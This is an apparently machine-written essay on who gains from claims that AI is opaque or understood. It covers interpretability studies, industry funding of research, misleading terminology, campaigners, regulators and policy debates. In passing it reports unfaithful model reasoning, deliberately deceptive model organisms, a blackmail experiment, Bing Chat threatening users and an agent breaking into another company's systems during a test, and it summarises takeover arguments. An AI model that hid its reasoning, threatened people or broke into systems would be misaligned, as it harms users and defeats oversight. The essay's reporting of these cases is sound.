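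Anthropic was also selling reasoning that users could see, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It could easily have advertised this as a view of how Claude thinks, but at the launch it warned in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that models very often seem to base decisions on things they don't mention in their reasoning, and that it couldn't rely on monitoring that reasoning to make strong arguments about safety. It published the 25 per cent figure weeks later.

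A month after the launch, Anthropic published an interpretability study under a bolder title, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). In one experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found signs that it had chosen "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed the activity that represented "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This change is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme.

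The text is more cautious than the title. It says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The accompanying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that the examples they chose to present were successes.

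## What researchers gain from each claim

Few papers report how often a method failed, as Anthropic's did. Conferences and journals prefer striking results, and a researcher who has spent a year finding nothing has little to show a hiring committee. Suppose 20 groups try a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting a promising result by luck. The chance that at least one group gets such a result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If only promising results are published, readers will see a success and none of the failures, even though nobody has misreported anything.

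Interpretability researchers can also choose what to explain. A large model has so many neurons that some will have neat explanations whatever the rest are like. Readers add to the pressure. Cammarata's early reviewers, for example, asked him for an overall score.

### Why it pays to call a problem grave but solvable

A researcher who announces complete success may have argued herself out of a job. A funder that wants the most progress for its money might value a grant like this:

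value of grant = importance of the problem × (chance of solving it with the grant − chance without it)

A research grant is worth a lot if it raises the chance of solving a problem from 10 to 40 per cent, but nothing if the problem is already solved or hopeless. Students choosing a subject reason in much the same way. Interpretability researchers therefore have a reason to understate how well people understand AI models today and to overstate how much their methods could soon reveal.

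Amodei's 2025 essay fits this pattern, since he expresses alarm at present ignorance and sets an ambitious goal for 2027. But a sincere researcher would probably say something similar, because people who think a problem is trivial or hopeless rarely spend a career on it. The effect resembles industrial selection, except that researchers select themselves. Interpretability researchers are probably more hopeful about interpretability than equally well-informed people who chose to work on something else.

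### Universities, companies and start-ups

Delaney, Guest and Williams point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that interpretability suits academics because it lends itself to papers and doesn't require the largest models. Working on small models also gives academics an incentive to believe that their findings hold for the large models they can't inspect.

The engineers an AI company wants to hire will notice its interpretability research, though most of its customers won't. Delaney and colleagues think progress in this research could help a company comply with rules that require explanations, and could also encourage governments to pass such rules. A company might therefore want to be known for excellent interpretability research without regulators concluding that it can now explain its models on demand.

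A start-up that sells interpretability, such as Goodfire, needs customers to believe that models are hard to understand without its product and much easier with it. Goodfire gains if people accept Cammarata's view that neurons are readable. Nanda, his critic, also has a stake, because his own team at Google DeepMind had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would look hasty if Cammarata were right.

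### Which safety topics companies study

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic, then asked how each topic might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Some of their results were:

| Topic | Papers | Reason to pursue it | Reason to avoid it |
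|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful | Some methods are years from use |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts staff; may help with rules on explanation | May bring such rules sooner |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators want them, and a company can shape its own | A failed test looks bad |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little commercial benefit | May alarm the public and create legal risk |
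| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate are more useful | Blame is hard to assign, so there is less pressure to act |

A model organism here is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study it, much as biologists study mice. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory will find it harder to tell a court that it didn't know, which is the same legal risk that encourages strategic ignorance. With safety evaluations, companies are tempted to make the tests too easy. Outside testers may be tempted too if AI companies prefer to hire whoever sets the easier test.

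The review is better evidence of what companies published than of why they published it. It bases its account of the incentives on reasoning, not company documents, and warns that companies keep some research private. It found no papers on interacting systems, partly because relevant DeepMind papers didn't meet its search criteria. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms, even though the incentives the review describes would discourage it. They also wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect the company's history and values more than commercial pressure.

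### The comparison with tobacco funding

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. In 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted that it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities the council had supported.

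The Abdallas looked up 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could establish the funding status of 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from at least one of 14 large technology companies. When they added past jobs at the companies and support during graduate study, the share rose to 84 per cent (125 of 148). Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 58 per cent (19 of 33) had received direct funding, and 97 per cent (32 of 33) had a tie of some kind.

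These percentages leave out the professors whose funding the Abdallas could not trace. Across all 267, the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. The 58 per cent figure for ethics also matches the figure for everybody who worked on AI (48 of 83), so the companies may have been paying for AI research with no special interest in ethicists. A tie could also be an internship many years earlier.

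*The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that academics at one conference rejected the Abdallas' study comparing technology companies to tobacco companies as "conspiratorial". That seems unfair, because the Abdallas say they can't prove that the technology companies meant to influence anyone. They concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They admit they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, because early readers insisted that peer review would protect them from bias. That reaction may well make complacent readers think, but it can also make them distrust good research.

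The computer scientist Rediet Abebe made the argument without referring to tobacco. A single researcher might manage to keep her work separate from her funding, she said, but if many take money from one source, "there's going to be a communal shift" towards work that serves that source (quoted in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*). Google reasoned similarly when it dismissed a campaign group's report on academics it had funded because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, was paying the group.

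### Newer figures, and whether ties change findings

Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10 per cent of those published between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding. The true share is probably higher, since authors don't always name their funders. The database lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. By the study's measure, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none.

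Counting employers gives a larger number. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28 per cent had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Under 3 per cent had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with academics.

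People who study industry influence can exaggerate too. The Abdallas found company ties in 10 of 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*. Gnewuch and colleagues report this as 59 per cent of papers on AI's social effects in top AI journals. The error is probably an honest slip, but it makes the problem look better documented than it was.

Researchers in other fields have compared studies' findings with their funding. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which the odds of a favourable conclusion were about seven times as high when industry had paid for the whole study. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for interpretability, and it would be harder to make. A food company nearly always wants research to show that its product is healthy, but an AI company may gain when papers overstate certainty, because it looks competent, or when they understate it, because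 that protects the company. Its influence could therefore push papers in either direction, and a simple count of favourable results would miss it.

Research on social media has a related difficulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that scientists with six or more papers on it in leading journals almost always had ties to social media companies. They could not tell whether the companies seek out prominent scientists or help make them prominent.

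### Google's review of sensitive topics

Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, 2020) gives clearer evidence that an employer changed what papers said. The reporters found that Google had begun asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying "sensitive topics", which included bias in Google's own services.

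One paper covered recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from "the real challenges". A draft raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Both statements can be true, depending on how a company designs the system, but they give readers opposite impressions.

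Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. Google published the paper after researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The researchers kept the embarrassing result but removed a passage on the legal risks.

The headline somewhat overstates the evidence, since the phrase about tone came from one manager and concerned one paper. But the review was company policy, and four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Google declined to comment. The papers Reuters described show how an employer can influence research, but none was about interpretability, so they aren't evidence that any employer has done this in that field.

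### Glosslighting

A researcher can give a stronger impression than the evidence supports by choosing a word with two meanings. The audience hears the familiar human meaning, and the researcher can fall back on a narrow technical one if anybody objects. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call this "glosslighting" in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*.

A well-known paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. The title calls this reasoning, but in the text Wei and his colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

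Suppose a hospital manager reads a paper title that uses the word "reasoning" to describe a model. She concludes that the model thinks a problem through and that the written steps are its thoughts, and she buys the product. A critic tells her about Anthropic's experiment with hints, which showed that the written steps can leave out what decided the answer. A defender of the title can reply that "reasoning" only ever meant writing some text before the answer, and that this improves scores. The reply is accurate, but it doesn't support what the manager believed when she made the purchase.

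A company can exploit the ambiguity of "understand" in the same way. It can say that it understands its model and, when asked why the model refused a loan, say it meant only that it knows how it trained the model. Speakers can also use ambiguity to understate what is known. They can call a system a "black box", which suggests that nobody can know anything about it, and when challenged say they meant only that nobody has a short description of its mechanism.

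LaCroix and colleagues say that a foreseeable misunderstanding is enough for glosslighting, even without an intention to deceive. Elsewhere they write more harshly of "wilful disregard" and of hype that serves "the accumulation of capital". Their evidence is published texts, which can show that an ambiguity is convenient but not that it is intended. They have no private emails or interviews in which anyone admits to choosing a word because it misleads. They also didn't test what readers take the words to mean.

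Wei's caveat suggests that he and his colleagues weren't trying to hide the question, though LaCroix and colleagues reply that a disclaimer doesn't excuse a misleading term. They have a point about titles, because many more people read a title than a disclaimer. But they tend to assume that a term's human meaning is false when applied to a model. If a model does work through a problem in the steps it writes, "reasoning" may be the right word. "Glosslighting" is itself a good example of the practice, because it combines "glossary" with "gaslight", which most people take to mean deliberate manipulation, while a footnote explains that gaslighting need not be intentional.

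### Checks on researchers' claims

Other researchers can repeat an experiment if they have the model. After Tigges and colleagues published their results on one open-weight model, inneratom-ai could apply the same limit to 23 others. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the rhyming experiment on Claude because the company keeps Claude's weights secret, so they can only try the method on other models.

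Rival laboratories have a reason to look for mistakes in each other's work. Researchers at Anthropic had promoted sparse autoencoders, so Google DeepMind gained something by showing the method's weaknesses. But its own team had also worked on sparse autoencoders, and its negative results made that work look less valuable. Rivalry is a weaker check on claims that benefit every laboratory, such as the claim that interpretability deserves more money.

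Some researchers correct claims that favour their own field or employer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was long a leading advocate of "agent foundations", which tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically, but moved away from it after becoming "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would produce significant results in time. Anthropic's researchers published their experiment with hints while the company was selling a model whose reasoning customers could read. Cammarata overturned his own best-known example of a tangled neuron, but his new view suits Goodfire, so this is a weaker example of someone speaking against their own interests. On a smaller scale, Delaney and colleagues found that faulty code had left relevant papers out of their review. They apologised, published a corrected version and left the old one online.

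These examples all come from published work. Nobody knows how many disappointing results went unpublished, and researchers at companies may need permission to release theirs.

### When a correction suits the person who makes it

Nanda and Gao, by contrast, had something to gain when they said that AI models were still poorly understood, disputing Andreessen Horowitz's claim that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Both worked on interpretability, and a field that exists to solve a problem benefits when people believe the problem is unsolved. Their word alone is therefore only weak evidence, because interpretability researchers might well say the same thing whether or not it was true.

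Listeners didn't have to take researchers' word that language models are poorly understood. OpenAI's 2023 project to explain the neurons in a language model had found hardly any that were interpretable, although a team building such a tool would much rather report a high score. That result also doesn't depend on whether an interpretability researcher or a venture capitalist quotes it.

Motive could still affect which results people quote. A researcher who wanted the problem to seem unsolved could mention every failure and leave out a success. Anyone who believed it was solved could respond by naming the method and letting others try it, but Andreessen Horowitz named none. Researchers also had a reason to announce a real solution, because it could have made them famous.

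## What campaigners, sceptics and governments gain from each claim

Most people who argue about AI in public have never trained a large model. Some campaign to stop companies building more powerful models, some think the technology is oversold, and some write the rules or buy the products. They depend on researchers' findings and can choose which to quote.

### Campaigners for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI models rather than design them. Training shapes what a model does on its training tasks, but doesn't determine what a far more capable model would aim for in situations unlike those tasks. Because nobody can read those aims in the weights, nobody can vouch for them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such a model would probably pursue something its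 makers never intended, and that humanity would not survive.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what each number in the program meant, whereas interpretability researchers can usually say only which concept a number in a language model seems connected to.

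They illustrate the difference with a demonstration from 2024, when language models often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined which parts of a small model were most active when it made this mistake. Some of these parts had previously responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought, but he also noted that the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

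Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can read a frontier model's aims from its weights, but their estimates of how little is understood have weaker support. They write that interpretability has achieved "not even one-thousandth" of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, then add that they didn't calculate this figure but stand by it. They also guess that the field is somewhere between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. The width of that range makes clear that it is a guess, but people who repeat the fraction tend to drop the caveat. The neuron studies of 2026 have since put rough labels on most neurons in several open-weight models, though a label such as "Colorado" explains far less than IBM's engineers could have explained about Deep Blue.

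A bigger difficulty is that opacity shows only that nobody can guarantee a model is safe. A critic can reply that if nobody can predict what a powerful AI would want, nobody can predict that it would be fatal either. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one can sometimes predict an outcome without the details, as someone who can't guess the winning lottery numbers can still predict that a given ticket will lose. They think very few of the aims that training might produce are compatible with human survival. Their conclusion depends on this claim, which evidence of opacity does little to support. Training differs from a lottery because developers reward the behaviour they want. The main disagreement is over how far that behaviour would carry over to a much more capable model.

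Campaigners for a halt gain donations, readers and urgency when people believe that nobody understands AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares also urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, which they said outsiders could expand more easily than their own work. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they needed models to stay mysterious. A breakthrough in interpretability might not change their conclusion much anyway, because they also hold that someone who could read an AI's mind still might not be able to change it.

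Other campaigners distrust the companies but accept their warnings. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a pause in development. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, responded that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. If the executives can't be trusted, their warnings add almost nothing to the case for strict rules, which then has to rest on other evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

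### Sceptics about machine minds

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that companies are selling ordinary software as if it were intelligence. Bender set out the reasoning in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, using a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts replying in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

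In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they string words together according to how often those words occur together. On this view, people already know enough about how the models work to reject claims that they think or want things, even if nobody has examined every weight.

Knowing how a model was made does justify some of this scepticism. A model that writes that it is afraid of being shut down has learned from a lot of text by frightened people, so the sentence is poor evidence that the model feels fear. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, makes a related point by citing Brian Bloomfield, who observed in 1987 that most people don't know how a television works either, but don't usually believe that it is intelligent. He thought the myths about computers came less from their opacity than from how they blur the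 boundary between people and machines. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that an AI system may have a mind because nobody understands it.

"It predicts the next word" describes the task a model learned, and there may be many ways to do that task. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude had chosen "rabbit" before starting the line that would end with it, which no one would have expected from the short description. The experiment shows that the description leaves out things that matter, though it doesn't show that Claude has a mind. The octopus analogy is also less accurate than it was in 2020, because companies now train models on images as well as text, and reward them when their answers and actions succeed. Even a complete account of the mechanism might not settle whether a model has a mind, because philosophers disagree about what a mind requires.

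Guest, a cognitive scientist, also writes that there is much reason to think AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us". She bases this mainly on what other industries did and how many academics the technology companies fund. Both are reasons to check what the companies say, but neither shows what anyone inside a particular company knows. It took millions of pages of documents to show what people inside the tobacco companies knew.

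Some sceptics think the companies profit from fear. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that cigarette makers asked for more research when the evidence turned against them, whereas AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. Executives can use distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones, but a story that impresses investors can also be true, and the break-in at Hugging Face, at least, did happen.

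Sceptics also have audiences to keep. Someone who became known for calling language models parrots would risk losing followers by conceding that the comparison no longer fits, as would someone who predicted the end of humanity and then withdrew the prediction. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by Soares arguing the opposite and invited readers to buy a subscription, so it could gain from the dispute whichever of them was right.

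### David Sacks and Jack Clark

In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalled being afraid as a child of the shapes in his dark bedroom. With the light on, they turned out to be clothes on a chair. But people who turn on the light and look at AI, he wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature". He said developers were growing systems they didn't fully understand, and that the public should press them to be more open.

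David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and was open about its disagreements. A week later Amodei added that SB 53, a Californian law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

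The exemption is a good reply to the complaint about start-ups, most of which earn far less than that. It is a weaker reply to the charge of capture, since Anthropic might still gain if a law required its large rivals to do safety work it already does. Sacks also had interests, as an investor and as an official who wanted fewer state rules. He has since started a political fund for AI and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

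The same article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices. He said that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm, but that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. This worry is more plausible than the idea that advocates are deliberately helping the companies, and it comes from someone on the campaigners' side.

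Clark's essay was accurate about how little developers understand. His word "creature" was less helpful, because it suggests an animal with its own purposes, which doesn't follow from the ignorance he admitted. Sacks gave a reason why Clark might want to make these claims, but didn't show that either was wrong.

### Payments to online creators

Both sides now pay people to spread their message. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on AI, had funded 30 projects by creators by April 2026, and its application form mentioned a budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, sponsors videos. The videos it posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 got about 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks, provided that 60 per cent of what they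 made in that time was about AI's effects on society.

Creators who take the money don't always agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, whose science channel carried an episode paid for by ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support. Since September 2026, its funding page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, has listed content about harmful incidents, loss of control and the industry's "race-to-replace" as a priority. Such funding can change what the public hears without anyone lying. It works like industrial selection, with the funder looking for people already interested in the dangers and helping them reach more viewers.

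Alarm also attracts viewers without any funder's help. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment, but hardly anyone watched it at first. He then found a detail deep in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video went on to reach 10 million views.

The industry's side has more money. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), has raised at least $50 million from the AI company Perplexity, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Its offshoot, Build American AI, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing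 regulation agenda* (2025). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August 2026. That is about 40 times what the Future of Life Institute's creator programme would spend in a year at $100,000 a month, though the comparison is rough because Build American AI also pays for advertising and other campaigns.

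Build American AI has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or a little over a dollar for each name. Transformer also reported that Public First Action, a rival group that says it is fighting "Big Tech", has only one disclosed donor, Anthropic.

The evidence about payments to pro-industry influencers is less direct. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, most of them favourable to the industry. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found that links in their posts passed through a tracking address that the marketing firm Urban Legend appears to use. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement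 and named Build American AI. The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show who hired the firm or how much anyone was paid, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is connected to The Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct and so has a reason to look harder at one side, but anyone can check the links.

Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who profits from anxiety over AI, cites WIRED for the claim that Build American AI offered TikTok creators $5,000 for each scripted video. It also repeats the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's account of an agency that offered her money to say AI was about to destroy humanity but would not name its client. She says she turned it down. If she is right, alarm about AI is sometimes paid for in secret, as optimism about it is.

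Companies pay far more to advertise their products. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026).

Little of this paid material is about how well anyone understands AI. The Future of Life Institute comes closest by writing that companies are racing to build general AI "despite having no way to control it", which is a fair worry about future systems but too sweeping for present ones. Build American AI's advertisements focus on beating China and keeping jobs in America, and if voters are thinking about those issues, the campaign doesn't need to claim that AI models are well understood.

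### Regulators

A regulator can cite the opacity of AI when it asks for new powers and more staff. The European Commission did so in a 2020 white paper, which listed the "black box effect" among the reasons officials might struggle to enforce existing laws. The AI Act followed in 2024, along with an AI Office in Brussels that has more than 100 staff. The Commission therefore gained from an argument about opacity, but there is no sign that it exaggerated. Researchers, most of whom did not share its incentive, were saying the same thing.

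Robert Califf gave a less self-serving example in early 2024, when he ran the US Food and Drug Administration. He said the agency might need to double in size to keep checking medical AI after its release, and that taxpayers didn't seem keen to pay for this. He was arguing that hospitals and others would have to do much of the checking.

It is harder to find a regulator that has exaggerated its understanding of a model to defend an approval. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Rost considers the agency's justification for these decisions adequate, partly because most of the devices use fixed algorithms whose logic people can examine. This description is Rost's rather than the agency's, and it overstates how easily people can examine the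 algorithms. "Fixed" means that the maker doesn't change the weights after approval, and a neural network with fixed weights can be just as hard to explain as any other. The FDA can defend an approval with test results, so it has little need to claim that it knows how a device works inside.

Rost thinks opacity becomes a different problem as models improve. A court could end the secrecy around COMPAS by ordering its maker to publish the formula. But a regulator could not learn from a frontier model's published weights how the model behaves when it detects no sign of testing. This is a reasonable argument for giving regulators more than a right to read documents. It also serves the interests of Rost's employer, the Superintelligence Governance Institute, which would have less to do if disclosure were enough. Rost acknowledges that he rated six cases by himself, and that the arrangements for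 the most advanced models may look weakest simply because they are voluntary.

Countries may also gain from opacity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that China and the United States can't reliably check each other's claims about AI. A third country that both trust, such as Singapore, South Korea or India, could offer to certify systems and translate between the two sets of rules. It could also use the uncertainty as a reason to delay choosing a side. If models were easy to read, the great powers would have less need for a go-between. But the go-between can't read the models either, so its certificates would be only as reliable as its tests and its access to records. The theory also depends on opacity lasting, and Tran is more confident that it is permanent than the recent work on neurons justifies.

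### Public agencies that buy AI

A public agency that uses an AI system has to defend its decisions in court, which gives it a reason to present the system as open to challenge. When Eric Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case about COMPAS, Wisconsin's attorney general replied that Loomis had been free to question the assessment and explain its possible flaws. He could do so, but without seeing how COMPAS weighted the factors it used.

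An agency can also benefit from not knowing how a system works. Houston's school district bought a formula from the software company SAS that scored teachers by their pupils' test results, and it used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let their claim go to trial. He noted that the district did not check the scores and that the teachers could not, because the formula was a trade secret. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

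The court record shows that the Houston district didn't check the scores, but not why. This looks like strategic ignorance, since a manager who can't explain a score can tell a teacher that the decision was out of his hands. But the district may instead have trusted a well-known supplier or had no statistician to spare. The Houston formula and COMPAS were ordinary statistics that their owners kept secret. There seems to be no equally well-documented case of a public buyer misstating how well anyone understands a large neural network.

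### The argument over waiting for evidence

Lawmakers have to decide what to do about AI while much about it is still unknown. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. There is a good case for this, because banning the wrong thing does harm of its own and governments are slow to repeal mistaken rules.

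Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence won't arrive by itself, and that what does arrive will be biased. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily count a model's openly racist statements, but not its subtler prejudices. A record of success can mislead; the space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

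That is why they would quickly introduce rules on what developers must record, even if limits on what developers may build have to wait. They call the recording requirements "process rules" and compare them to nutrition labels on food. The limits are "substantive rules", like a ban on an ingredient.

A small calculation supports both sides. Suppose that a type of AI product is dangerous with probability p. If it is, it does harm of 100 a year. Banning it would cost 30 a year in lost benefits, and making companies report on it would cost 2 a year and reveal after a year whether it is dangerous. (The figures are invented.) On present evidence, a ban is worth its cost only if

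p × 100 > 30

so p has to be above 30 per cent. The reports let lawmakers ban the product only if it really is dangerous, which saves 100 − 30 in that case. From the second year on, they are worth their cost if

p × (100 − 30) > 2

so p has to be above only about 3 per cent. If p is 20 per cent, Bommasani and his co-authors are right that the evidence doesn't justify a ban, and Casper and his are right that lawmakers should demand the reports. If lawmakers did neither, they would go on losing 20 a year on average without ever finding out.

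The calculation assumes that the reports reveal the truth, which bland reports written by lawyers would not do. It also assumes that the first year's harm is bearable. If the danger is a single catastrophe, a report may come too late, so the case for acting early is much stronger.

Casper and his co-authors dismiss the burden of reporting too quickly when they call the extra paperwork negligible beside the many large-scale risks from AI. They should compare it with how much the paperwork would reduce those risks. They make a better objection to the milestones proposed by Bommasani and his co-authors, who asked, for example, for a taxonomy of risks without saying what would count as finishing one, when researchers had already published a taxonomy. If nobody can tell when the evidence is good enough, the wait for it can continue indefinitely.

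They also found that five of the seventeen authors had ties to companies that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded start-ups. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't specify which. Readers should have had this information, especially since cigarette makers had also called for more research. But these ties don't refute the article's argument. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the other twelve, has argued with Sayash Kapoor that estimates of the risk from general AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. Casper has a stake too, since he has argued for giving outside auditors deeper access to models, and laws requiring such audits would create work for people in his field.

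The two camps have since moved closer on rules that produce information. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models, with Bommasani as one of its lead writers. The report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list of fifteen goals. A few weeks later, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors wrote in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. In September the governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As of February 2025, the United States had fully met only one of the fifteen goals, by having a national AI institute, while the European Union had met nine.

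The argument in late 2026 is mostly about substantive rules. Several of the bills now before Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, which is the sort of heavy commitment Bommasani and his co-authors had in mind. Lawmakers also have evidence they lacked in 2024, when California's governor could object that the risks were hypothetical. An agent has since broken into another company's systems during a test, but lawmakers can't tell from one break-in how often such things would happen or whether a licence would have prevented it. Neither camp has said how much evidence a government should need before it blocks a model for six months, which would do far less harm than a permanent ban if the government turned out to be wrong.

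## How an outsider can test a claim of opacity or of understanding

Lawmakers, patients, journalists and hospital buyers have to judge claims about AI systems that they didn't build and can't inspect. They can still learn a lot by asking for evidence a layperson can read, such as a count of mistakes or a prediction written down in advance.

### Restating the claim

"Nobody can explain how this AI makes its decisions" is too vague to test. An outsider first has to find out which system and version the speaker means, what people use it for, which of the five kinds of knowledge is missing, and who lacks it. The answer might be that the staff of one hospital can't say why version 3 of a scanning model cleared a particular patient. That could be true even if the maker knows that version 3 misses 8 per cent of tumours. If the patient's lawyer needs only the miss rate, she doesn't need to know why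 the model cleared the patient.

Claims of understanding can also be narrower than they sound. A company that says "We understand our model" may mean only that it can list the ten inputs that most affected a score. An outsider can test such a claim by asking what the company would expect to see if it were false. If the company can't say, no evidence could support the claim either.

### Weighing the speaker

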